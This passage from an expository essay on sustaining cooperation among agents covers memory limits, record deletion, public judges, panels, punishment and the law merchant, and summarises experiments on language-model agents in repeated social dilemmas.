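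In the standard game, the two limits on forgiveness happen to be equal because b is exactly twice c. Where payoff memory does matter, cooperation came close to the level reached with full averages once agents remembered just two or three payoffs.

These results don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues, because "memory" means something different in each study. In both versions of the simulation, agents chose their moves by looking at only one previous round. The versions differed in how agents decided whether to change their strategy.

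| Study | What agents remember | What they use it for | Effect of more memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | A partner's recent moves | Choosing a move | Cooperation highest with two meetings visible |
| Cinar and Bingol | Which partners defected | Deciding whom to deal with | Cooperators do better relative to defectors |
| Glynatsi and colleagues | Recent payoffs | Deciding whose strategy to copy | More cooperation |

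A delivery platform could therefore limit its routing agents' memory to each other's last few moves, while the agents' owners compare earnings over many deliveries before replacing an agent.

### Deleting entries after a term

Laws and companies often limit how long a record lasts. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, note that credit records in the United States show a bankruptcy for seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that Amazon summarises a seller's last 12 months. Studies they cite found that people's credit scores and access to loans jump when a bankruptcy disappears from their record, so deletion does deprive lenders of information.

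Bhaskar and Thomas asked what lenders should see before an entry in a borrower's record expires. In their model, each lender meets a given borrower only once, and borrowers repay only if a default would shut them out of future loans. Some defaults are accidental, so exclusion should be temporary. But the market in the model collapses if lenders can see the exact date of every recent default.

Suppose a default stays on record for three periods, and a borrower repays only if defaulting would exclude her from credit for three more periods. If she gets a loan in her last period of exclusion and repays it, her record will be clean next period, but if she defaults, she faces three more periods without credit. She therefore has as much reason to repay as a borrower with a clean record. A lender who can see the date of her default knows this and profits by lending to her.

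That cuts exclusion to two periods. A borrower in her second period now knows that lenders will accept her in the next, so she has the same incentives as somebody with a clean record, and lenders will lend to her too. The same reasoning removes the remaining period. Borrowers then have no exclusion to fear, so none of them repay, and lenders stop lending.

Lenders can avoid this if they see only whether a borrower is labelled "bad", meaning she has defaulted at least once in the last three periods. A borrower who has just defaulted already faces two more periods of exclusion. Defaulting again would add only one, so she would default if she got a loan. Lenders can't tell her apart from a borrower whose exclusion is about to end, so they have good reason to refuse both, and this keeps the punishment in place.

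In this model, one side moves first and only the other can cheat, so its results don't carry over directly to the standard game, where both agents can cheat at once. The model also requires that deleted information can't be recovered. Anyone can keep a copy of a public blockchain, so agents using a registry stored on one could still look up the dates that the label hides.

A limited record can also produce cycles like the patient cheat's. Bhaskar and Thomas describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) in which buyers see a limited number of a seller's past decisions but not how much it sold. As the seller builds up a good record, its sales grow and cheating becomes more profitable, so it eventually cheats and then starts again. But in a model by Ekmekci (2011), where buyers observe a seller's conduct imperfectly, reputations fade in the long run if records last for ever, and limited records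 can preserve those reputations.

The safe amount of forgetting depends partly on whether the record contains mistakes. In the model of *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, agents act once when young and once when old. A young agent that defects on a cooperator gets a stigma, a mark that its next partner sees. Honest agents cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. Strategic agents care only about their own payoffs, but this single mark can be enough to make them cooperate while young.

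Suppose the platform clears a share ρ of these marks before the next partner can see them, and a share π of agents are honest. With the standard game's gain from defecting, there is an equilibrium in which all young strategic agents cooperate with clear partners only if

ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(2π).

If 80% of agents are honest, the platform can clear at most 37.5% of the marks. If it clears all of them, every strategic agent defects. Clearing marks has no benefit in this model, because honest agents never get one by mistake.

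Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, are more favourable to deletion. They study a market where sellers' quality changes over time, and find that when average quality is low, trade always breaks down if records are kept forever, but deleting records at the right time can sustain it. A likely reason is that a seller with a bad record can't attract the customers who would notice that it has improved. They find that buyers and sellers do best overall when good records are kept for a short time and bad records for a long but limited time.

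This advice could be applied to the beta score by using separate forgetting factors for good and bad ratings. Suppose good ratings keep a factor of 0.9 and bad ones get 0.97. The cheat that defects every fifth round would then score only about 0.51 after each defection, well below the threshold of 0.7. An honest agent with a 1% error rate would typically still score about 0.8 just after a mistake. But an agent that reformed after defecting for a long time would have to cooperate 73 times to regain trust, instead of 13, and many of its partners would defect on it in the meantime.

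## What happens when language-model agents remember more?

A developer can now put a record of hundreds of past rounds into a language model's prompt. Unlike a person's memory, this record doesn't fade, and the agent rereads all of it before every move. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that longer records usually made agents cooperate less.

The researchers used the four games of Tewolde and colleagues, with the standard game's payoffs multiplied by 100. Copies of one model played each other in pairs, or in threes in the public goods game. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to maximise their total long-run payoff, gave the chance of another round as 99% and asked for written reasoning before each move. Matches lasted up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each setting three times on seven models that anyone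 can download.

Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 pairings of seven models with four games. The table shows how often agents cooperated in some of these pairings.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
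| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Having no history was usually bad for cooperation too. With no history, six of the seven models cooperated in at most 11% of rounds in the public goods and trust games. This makes sense for a self-interested agent, because a partner that sees no history can't reward past cooperation.

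None of the ten pairings that Liu and colleagues call "memory immune" cooperated much less with 80 visible rounds than with two. Liu and colleagues say that all ten stayed at 95% or above whatever the history length, but Qwen dropped to 90% in the trust game with ten visible rounds.

Five of these ten pairings are in the prisoner's dilemma, so in the standard game a longer history harmed only two of the seven models. The other five cooperated in practically every round once they could see any history, so their long records contained almost nothing but cooperation and gave them no reason to defect. The researchers didn't add noise, so we don't know whether these models would have kept cooperating if a long record had included a few accidental defections.

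Some of the declines are also less serious than they look. In the traveller's dilemma, only the highest price, 5, counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so its agents had mostly settled on a price of 4. The losses were larger in the trust game, where full cooperation pays 10 points a round and mutual defection pays 4. Gemma 3 12B earned 8.59 points a round with two visible rounds and 5.19 with 80.

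Some of the averages mean little because they come from only three runs. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures would result if the agents cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two.

### Replacing the record

A long history could harm cooperation because of what it contains or because models handle long prompts badly. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both agents cooperated. The table compares the results with those for a real two-round history.

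| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented records, so a long prompt doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the history, not its length, reduces cooperation. The evidence that content matters is good, but the test can't rule out some effect of length. A record of 78 rounds of cooperation is a strong reason to cooperate and could outweigh any such effect. Filling the same space with neutral text would test length better.

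The table also separates the effect of shortening the history from the effect of adding invented rounds. Cutting Gemma's history from 80 rounds to two raised its cooperation by about 42 percentage points, and adding the invented rounds raised it by another 33. For the two Llama models, adding the invented rounds raised cooperation by more than 40 points.

The benefit disappeared quickly as the records included more real rounds. With 40 invented rounds followed by 40 real ones, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 12% of the time. In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers tried invented records that mixed mutual cooperation and mutual defection in roughly the proportions of the agents' real play. When two real rounds followed these invented ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time, compared with 42% when every invented round was cooperative.

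The models' written reasoning suggests how a bad record keeps agents defecting. With two visible rounds, a Gemma agent in the trust game decided to try cooperating again after its partner had defected, partly to break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, it wrote that its partner always defected and that there was no reason to change. One cooperative move is half of a partner's visible record over two rounds but only an eightieth over 80. Ma and colleagues saw students have similar difficulty recovering from mutual defection.

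### Pairing short and long memories

Liu and colleagues also let agents that could see two past rounds play against agents that could see 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less in all five models they tested. The gap was 28 points for Llama 4 Scout. However, player 1 always had the short history and player 2 the long one, and only one player in this game can gain by betraying the other. Some of the gap may therefore come from the players' roles, which Liu and colleagues could have checked by swapping the histories.

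Results were mixed in the public goods game, where all players have the same role. When one agent with a short history played two with long histories, its contribution rate was higher than theirs by 33 percentage points with GPT-OSS-20B and 22 with Mistral 7B. The gap was about 5 points with Gemma and close to zero with the two Llama models. Groups of three Llama 4 Scout agents even contributed more when one or two had a long history than when all had a short one.

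The researchers describe the short history as a form of forgiveness, but it can be expensive for the agent that forgives. In the GPT-OSS-20B group, the agent with the short history contributed 37.7% of the time and the other two 5%. The average number of contributions per round was therefore 0.477, and each one paid every member half a point. The average payoffs were:

- short history: 1 − 0.377 + 0.5 × 0.477 = 0.86
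- long history: 1 − 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.477 = 1.19

The forgetful agent earned less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Its partners were copies of the same model and hadn't been built to exploit it.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time when prompted only for a move, but 7% of the time when it had to reason first. This comparison overstates the usual effect, because Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest gap for each model.

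At that history length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 pairings, lower in four and the same in seven. Gemma, by contrast, contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. Removing the reasoning didn't always prevent the decline. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% with two visible rounds to 2% with 80.

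Without reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public good 79% of the time at a history length of three, close to its 71% with reasoning, but never contributed at any other length. Several other models show a similar jump at the same length, so some of those runs may have included reasoning by mistake.

The researchers counted words in more than 378,000 written explanations to see what the reasoning focused on. They compared words they considered forward-looking, such as "future" and "signal", with those they considered defensive or focused on the past, such as "risk" and "betray". With 80 visible rounds, the forward-looking share was 50% in the ten immune pairings and 34% in the other 18. Cooperative words became rarer as histories grew, while words about betrayal and danger stayed about as common.

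These counts are weak evidence of what made an agent cooperate. "Consistently" counts as a word about the past, so an agent scores as less forward-looking if it plans to keep cooperating because both players have "consistently" done so. "Mutual benefit" counts as forward-looking even in a description of earlier rounds. Agents with a good record will write more about mutual benefit, so the words may reflect that record rather than the cause of the next move.

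A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma. It did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

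But 98% of the explanations chosen for their forward-looking style ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It may even have learned just to pick the label "A0", which in the published rules means cooperate in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, "A0" is the lowest price, so repeating the label can't explain the improvement there. Training was also least reliable in that game. At some history lengths, agents still ended up undercutting each other in between an eighth and a quarter of runs.

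One way to check what the trained model has learned is to have it play a partner that always defects. If it has learned to consider the future, it should stop cooperating, because that partner will never reciprocate. If it has learned to cooperate regardless, it will keep cooperating, and the partner can exploit it in every round.

### Is a false record a kind of forgetting?

If a platform adds invented cooperation to an agent's record of its partner, it deceives the agent, even if the aim is to restore trust. The agent then believes something false about its partner, whereas forgetting leaves it with less information.

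The difference matters most when the partner is a defector. Suppose a partner has defected in each of the last 80 rounds, and an agent judges it with Jøsang and Ismail's score, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), without decay. The score depends on which record the agent sees:

| Record | Cooperative rounds (r) | Defections (s) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 80 real rounds | 0 | 80 | 0.01 |
| Last 2 real rounds | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
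| 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones | 78 | 2 | 0.96 |

An agent that trusts partners with a score of at least 0.7 would refuse to cooperate if shown either real record. It would cooperate if shown the false one, and would continue to in every later round because the platform keeps replacing old defections with cooperation. With δ = 0.99, a match lasts 100 rounds on average. The defector would expect 300 points instead of the 200 from mutual cooperation, and the deceived agent would get nothing.

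A language model doesn't calculate this score, and it may give more weight to the last two rounds. If it cooperates with a permanent defector in a share p of rounds, the defector averages 1 + 2p points, so defecting earns more than mutual cooperation when p is above 1/2. Liu and colleagues didn't measure p. Llama 3.3 with a false record cooperated 97% of the time, but its partner was a copy of itself with its own false record, not a permanent defector.

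A platform could instead shorten the record without falsifying it. Suppose one partner defected in the first 16 of 80 rounds and then reformed, while another defected in every fifth round. Both defected 16 times, so the count alone doesn't distinguish them. A two-round history doesn't either in three rounds out of five, because it shows only cooperation for both. A summary that gives the count and the round of the latest defection does distinguish them. Liu and colleagues leave summaries and selective forgetting to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would use such a summary well.

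### When the partner really is a defector

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had agents play 20-round matches against a program that always defected. Late in the match, they removed the program's defections from the agent's history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. They used Axelrod's payoffs and tested GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

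The deletions didn't restore cooperation. It fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in every group, including by 5.4 points in the group whose history had no deletions. Among agents that could see their history, that group had the largest fall, at 10 points. Monoli and colleagues interpret the overall decline as evidence that erasing the defections deepened the collapse, but the experiment doesn't show that deletion reduced cooperation.

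Defecting is the best reply to a permanent defector, so the agents' failure to cooperate wasn't a mistake. Seeing only the last three or seven rounds gave them no new reason to trust the partner, because it had defected in all of those rounds too.

The experiment is more useful for measuring how memory protects agents from a defector. Before the deletions, agents that could see their history cooperated in 17% of rounds, compared with 34% for agents that couldn't. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector averaged about 1.7 points a round against agents with a history and 2.4 against those without. Nearly all the agents with a history cooperated in the first round and stopped as soon as they saw a defection.

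Deleting a record may also leave traces of it elsewhere. In half of the runs, agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the deletion. An agent could then lose the list of its partner's defections but still read its earlier conclusion that the partner was untrustworthy. After the partner's defections were deleted, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents with reflections and by 0.8 among those without. In the untouched group, the falls were 7.8 and 2.9 points, so reflections were associated with larger falls in cooperation even when nothing had been deleted. Still, a developer who wants an agent to forget an offence would have to remove it from the agent's notes as well as from the game record.

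### Apologies and one round of memory

An apology gives an agent a reason to forgive its partner without deleting any of its memory. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this on more capable models than those above (Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). They told two copies of a model how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. In some trials, the prompt also described one earlier round and whether each agent had apologised after it.

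This extra round made a large difference to Mistral. When one agent had cooperated and the other had defected, the cooperator always apologised, although it had done nothing wrong. All 30 of these trials ended in mutual defection without the earlier round, but 103 of 480 ended in mutual cooperation with it, almost all of them after an earlier round in which both had cooperated. About 120 trials had such an earlier round, so as many as 86% of those may have ended in mutual cooperation. As with the invented records, the effect depended on whether the extra history was good.

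Claude used the history differently. After defecting on a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% of the time if only Claude had apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whatever the history.

An agent can exploit its victims if they forgive often enough after an apology. When GPT-5.5 had defected on a cooperator and apologised, its victim cooperated in the next round 66% of the time. If victims in the standard game forgave that often, an agent that defected, apologised and went back to cooperating would gain 1 point from the defection and lose an average of 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 points in the next round. Gemini's victims forgave 46% of the time, which would raise the expected loss to 1.08 points, more than the gain.

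Making the offender compensate the victim could remove the profit. In another experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents that apologised take over some of their victim's penalty points. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 trials after defecting on a cooperator, and both agents cooperated next in all 29. Mistral did so in all 30, but mutual cooperation followed in only one. Because the agents chose whether to compensate their victims, these results don't establish what effect compensation has.

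A victim that sees only the latest round can't tell a first apology from a tenth, so apologizing after each defection would keep working. One extra round of history is too little to test whether models would eventually stop accepting apologies from a partner that keeps defecting.

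## Which combinations of the three hold up?

Reputation, institutions and forgetting each solve some problems and make others worse. The table shows how they affect six of the failures described so far.

| Problem | Reputation | Institution | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners keep changing | Helps: strangers find out who defects | Helps: a sanction works whoever the partner is | Hurts if strangers can't see recent defections |
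| Honest errors | Hurts: an error follows the agent to new partners | Helps if a judge corrects the error, hurts if it punishes the agent | Helps: the error eventually stops counting |
| Agents disagree about who is good | Hurts if each agent keeps its own list | Helps: everyone uses one judgement | Clears old disagreements but doesn't prevent new ones |
| Defectors take new names | Fails: the record stays with the old name | Helps if it checks owners or charges for names | Doesn't help: a new name has no past to forget |
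| Offenders retaliate against enforcers | Mixed: refusing to help is cheap, but bad ratings invite revenge | Helps: a central enforcer is hard to hurt | Helps to end feuds |
| The enforcer is corrupt | Helps if agents can avoid a judge known to be corrupt | Creates the problem | Hurts if the enforcer sells deletions |

Reputation works poorly when there are errors, when agents disagree, and when they take new names. An institution can help with all three problems, so reputation and institutions work well together as long as the institution stays honest. Forgetting helps mainly with errors, and something else must stop defectors from exploiting it.

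### Paying for a public judge

When agents that follow stern judging keep private lists, a few errors make their opinions of each other practically random. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) calculated what agents would pay for a public judge that prevents this. In each round, the judge checks one of each agent's donations and announces whether the agent is good or bad. The judge can't fine anybody, so agents punish bad agents themselves by refusing to help them, which saves the punishers points.

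Every agent meets every other agent once a round, and each meeting amounts to playing the standard game once. The table shows the average payoff per meeting when almost everybody follows the norm and the judge gets 10% of its judgements wrong.

| | Agent that follows the norm | Lone defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents judge for themselves | 1.5 | 2 |
| A public judge | 1.9 | 1.36 |

Without the judge, any given partner has a 50% chance of thinking an agent good, however the agent behaves. Defectors get as much help as anyone else and give none, so defection spreads until everybody earns 1 point. With the judge, agents that follow the norm have a good reputation 90% of the time and a lone defector has one 18% of the time. (Some of the defector's good reputations come from refusing to help agents that the judge had wrongly called bad.)

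Agents with a public judge whose error rate is u end up with (b − c)(1 − u) more points per meeting than agents who judge for themselves, who get only the payoff for mutual defection. The difference here is 0.9 points, so self-interested agents would give up at most that much per meeting to keep the judge.

The judge needs this money, but each agent would rather let the others pay. Kessinger and Plotkin suggest auditing agents at random and giving a bad reputation to any that haven't paid. They prove that this stops otherwise cooperative agents from evading the tax if the chance of an audit is greater than the tax divided by the maximum tax. If the tax is 0.18 points, a fifth of the maximum, auditing slightly more than a fifth of agents each round would be enough.

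An agent might also bribe the judge. A defector that evades the tax of 0.18 and buys a good reputation every round earns 3 points per meeting before paying the bribe, while an honest taxpayer earns 1.72. The bribe must therefore cost more than 1.28 points to deter it. A judge that loses its post for taking a bribe also loses its salary, the taxes of the whole population, which is 180 points on the same scale with 1,000 agents. The judge will therefore want a bribe of at least 180 times the chance that an audit exposes it. Auditing the judge in about one round in 140 is enough to raise that minimum above 1.28 points.

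A lower tax makes the judge cheaper to bribe because it reduces the judge's salary, so the platform has to audit more often. If the tax is 0.045 points, the salary falls to 45 and the judge has to be audited in about one round in 39.

Kessinger and Plotkin consider only one briber at a time. If an owner with ten agents bribed the judge for all of them, the judge would still risk only one salary, so each agent could pay a tenth as much. Audits would then have to be about ten times as frequent.

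Auditing agents for tax evasion can also backfire. A defector might bribe the judge only when an audit catches it evading the tax. If the chance of an audit is 20%, this defector earns 1.69 points before bribes, slightly less than an honest taxpayer. If the chance is 50%, it earns 2.18, because each bribe buys a good reputation that it wouldn't otherwise have. Auditing agents more often may therefore require auditing the judge more often too.

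Agents that already agree within their group, as one provider's agents might if they shared a list, will also pay less for a judge that serves everybody, because they cooperate within the group anyway. Kessinger and Plotkin point out that this leaves the judge more open to corruption.

### How tolerant should the judges be?

A panel can replace the single judge. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) compares tolerant panels, which call an agent good if at least one member does, with strict panels, which do so only if every member does. If two members each have an independent 2% chance of misjudging an agent, a tolerant panel wrongly calls a good agent bad only 0.04% of the time, but wrongly calls a bad agent good about 4% of the time. For a strict panel, these two error rates are swapped.

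Whether a strict or tolerant panel works better depends on the norm. Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated 50 agents with b five times c. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under simple standing and stern judging. Tolerant panels did best under image scoring and under a norm called shunning, in which a donor earns a good reputation only by helping a good recipient. Under these two norms, an agent can lose its good reputation by refusing to help a bad agent. Its next partner then faces the same problem, so bad reputations spread. A tolerant panel slows this spread by overlooking occasional refusals. Panels usually needed only two members.

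Tolerance partly repairs the basic flaw in image scoring, which is that refusing a defector hurts an agent's own score. Suppose each of two panel members looks at a different donation decision, chosen at random. If 4% of recipients are bad and an agent refuses all of them, both members will pick a refusal only 0.16% of the time. In the standard game, the agent saves 0.04 points a round by refusing and loses about 0.003 through damage to its reputation.

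But an agent could use the same tolerance to refuse good recipients. If it refuses a quarter of all recipients, it saves 0.25 points a round. Both panel members will pick a refusal one time in sixteen, which loses the agent 2/16 = 0.125 points. It therefore does better than an agent that always helps. The simulations didn't include such an agent, because every agent helped everyone, helped nobody or followed reputations.

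Agents also need a reason to use the panel's judgements instead of their own. When everyone else follows the panel, an agent that relies on its own judgement will sometimes refuse a partner the others consider good, and get a bad reputation for it. The first agents to follow a panel have less reason to do so. Under stern judging, an agent that follows a tolerant panel while the others judge privately will help most of its partners, but half of them will still think it bad. An agent that follows a strict panel will think most others bad and save points by refusing to help them. Strict panels therefore gained followers more easily in the simulations, and good reputations became more common as more agents followed them.

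### Averaging opinions instead

Agents may be able to agree on each other's reputations without a judge. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, modelled agents that rate each other from 0 to 1 and regularly move their ratings towards the population's average. If agents give equal weight to their own rating and the average, each exchange halves the differences between their ratings, so ten exchanges reduce them to about a thousandth of their original size.

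However, agents can agree on ratings that are too low. In this model agents also help in degrees, so a donor gives a recipient it rates 0.9 only 90% of full help. Let h be the amount of help and m the recipient's rating. The donor's new rating is

- under stern judging: 1 − h − m + 2hm
- under simple standing: 1 − m + hm.

Suppose that after some errors all agents rate each other 0.9. The table shows their ratings over the next four updates if nobody makes another mistake.

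| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern judging | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Stern judging requires a donor to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. When a recipient is mostly good and slightly bad, partial help slightly violates both requirements, so the donor's rating drops. Simple standing doesn't penalise help to bad recipients, so ratings recover. A public judge that announces only "good" or "bad" prevents the decline under stern judging because it never gives intermediate ratings such as 0.9.

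Of the leading eight norms, only the four that approve when a good agent helps a bad one keep cooperation stable after errors. Consistent standing did best in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, but it isn't one of those four. Ratings under it settle at about 0.65.

Mun and colleagues found that even with the four stable norms, slightly different assessment rules can drift into the population, because agents that use them do no worse than the rest. Averaging also counts every name equally, so on a platform where names are free, an owner with thousands of them could largely decide the average.

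### Adding punishment to reputation

With any of these methods, agents could punish a bad agent as well as refuse to help it. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes two experiments in which Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested reputation and punishment together on students at the University of Erfurt. Students in groups of eight played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Before each round, they chose between a version that let them punish each other and one that didn't. In the first experiment, players could earn a reputation in both versions. In the second, they couldn't earn one in either.

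At first, 70% of players chose the version without punishment in both experiments. When reputations were available, more and more players moved to the version with both reputations and punishment. That version produced the largest contributions, with about a third as much punishment as the version with punishment alone. Players punished free-riders rarely but more harshly. Since players chose their own version, those most willing to cooperate may have gathered in the one with both, so the result doesn't establish that adding punishment would help a group that hadn't chosen it.

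Kim and Murase worked out when punishment should help. Their model of reputation fading can be seen as a kind of forgetting, in which donors can read a recipient's reputation only with probability q. When they can't read it, they treat the recipient as good. A good agent therefore always gets help worth b, while a bad one gets help only when donors can't read its reputation, so it receives (1 − q)b on average. A good reputation is worth the difference:

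b − (1 − q)b = qb.

A donor gives up c to help, so helping leaves the donor better off only if qb > c, or b/c > 1/q. In the standard game, this requires donors to be able to read more than half of all reputations.

Now suppose that donors can give up α points to take β points away from an agent they know to be bad. A bad agent that a donor recognises misses out on b and also loses β, so a good reputation is worth q(b + β). This must be more than c, or agents won't help. It must also be more than α, because the norm gives a bad reputation to donors that don't punish bad agents, and they must mind this more than the cost of punishing. The condition becomes

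q(b + β) > max(c, α).

If punishers lose 1 point and the agents they punish lose 3, agents in the standard game need to read only slightly more than a fifth of all reputations to sustain cooperation, instead of half. Agents lose almost no points by punishing, because nearly all of them cooperate and few have a bad reputation.

Punishment is much less useful when observers often assign the wrong reputation. If they do this with probability m, an agent in the standard game averages 2 − m points a round without punishment and 2 − 5m with it. At an error rate of 10%, punishment lowers the average from 1.9 points to 1.5. At 20%, it lowers the average to 1, the same as if everybody defected. Kim and Murase find punishment effective when donors can't read reputations or observers mistake defection for help, but ineffective when observers assign wrong reputations or agents often fail to help by accident.

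Cooperation suffers more when reputations fade than when observers miss some of what donors do. Missed donations don't weaken the incentive to help, because reputations then last longer, which makes up for the lower chance of being seen.

This argument requires agents to stay around long enough to recover from a bad reputation. If observers saw only one donation in a hundred, a bad agent with five rounds left would have almost no chance of recovering, and therefore little reason to help. The argument also requires public reputations. When agents keep private lists, those that see different donations disagree more often.

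### How long should exclusion last?

A bad record can also expire after a fixed term. The longer agents refuse to cooperate with a known defector, the less it gains by defecting, but the more an honest agent loses after a mistake. If an institution also fines defectors, the term can be shorter.

Take the standard game with δ = 0.8. An excluded agent earns 1 point a round instead of 2. Counting each round at the probability that it takes place, exclusion for n rounds costs the agent

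0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ.

| Rounds of exclusion | Expected loss if others see every defection | Expected loss if they see half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 1.18 |
| For ever | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Defecting gains 1 point, so exclusion must last two rounds if others see every defection and four if they see half. Suppose an institution adds a fine, F, each time an agent gets caught. With half of defections seen, two rounds are enough again if

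½(1.44 + F) > 1, or F > 0.56.

The offender will pay a fine slightly above this if refusing would mean permanent exclusion, because it would lose 4 points by refusing and about 2 by paying the fine and accepting two rounds of exclusion. If others see fewer than a quarter of defections, even permanent exclusion can't deter an agent, and the institution has to rely on fines.

A fine also wastes fewer points than exclusion. When an agent is excluded, each of its partners loses a point too, because neither side cooperates. On average, a four-round exclusion destroys about 4.7 points in total and a two-round exclusion about 2.9, while a fine that goes to the victim destroys none.

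### A judge that clears paid debts

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, analysed a system in which exclusion lasts until the offender pays. The model takes its inspiration from merchants' courts in medieval Europe. Traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past, so without help they would all defect. A judge, called the law merchant, keeps the records. Each round has five steps:

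- Each agent can pay the judge a fee to find out whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
- The two agents play a prisoner's dilemma.
- An agent that cooperated with a defector can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it asked about its partner first.
- If the complaint is justified, the judge orders the offender to pay damages to the victim.
- The offender pays or refuses. The judge can't force it to pay, but keeps any unpaid judgment on record permanently.

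Two agents cooperate only if both have asked the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment. The judge's records let strangers recognise an offender, and paying the judgment removes the offence from the record.

For this to work, every step must be worthwhile for the agent that takes it. In the standard game with δ = 0.8 and a fee of 0.1 points, an agent in good standing earns 0.9 points a round more than it would from mutual defection. It expects four more rounds, so its good standing is worth 3.6 points. If payments waste nothing, the damages must be

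- at least 1 point, or defecting would pay
- at least the cost of a complaint, or victims wouldn't complain
- at most 3.6 points, or offenders would rather leave than pay.

Paying may cost the offender more than the victim receives, for example if the offender has to sell something at a loss. Let J be the damages, f(J) what they cost the offender, Q the fee and C the cost of a complaint. If mutual cooperation pays 1 point more than mutual defection, the full condition is

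(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(g, f(C)),

where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator. If half of every payment goes to waste, the victim can receive at most 1.8 points, and nobody will bring a complaint that costs more than that.

Checking a partner's record helps deter defectors, which benefits everybody, so each agent would prefer to leave the checking to others. The rule about asking first prevents this kind of second-order free-riding, because an agent that doesn't ask can't complain afterwards, and its partner will defect on it. The fees also pay the judge in rounds without disputes. If the threat of complaints and damages works, no agent has to complain or pay damages, so agents earn 1.9 points a round.

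Clearing a record after payment is safer than letting it fade with time. The cheat that defected every fifth round could exploit a decaying score because its offences counted for less as it cooperated. Under the law merchant, it would owe damages for each defection and gain nothing. An honest agent that defects by mistake can pay slightly more than 1 point and keep trading.

The model assumes that the judge always discovers the truth. If victims could prove only half of all defections, the damages would have to be at least 2 points, which is still below the limit of 3.6. But if they could prove fewer than about 28%, damages large enough to deter defection would be too large for offenders to pay willingly.

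Offenders also mustn't be able to take new names for free, or none would pay damages. If damages are 1 point, the entry fee of 1.25 points that deters defectors at δ = 0.8 is also enough here. The fee must rise in proportion to the damages.

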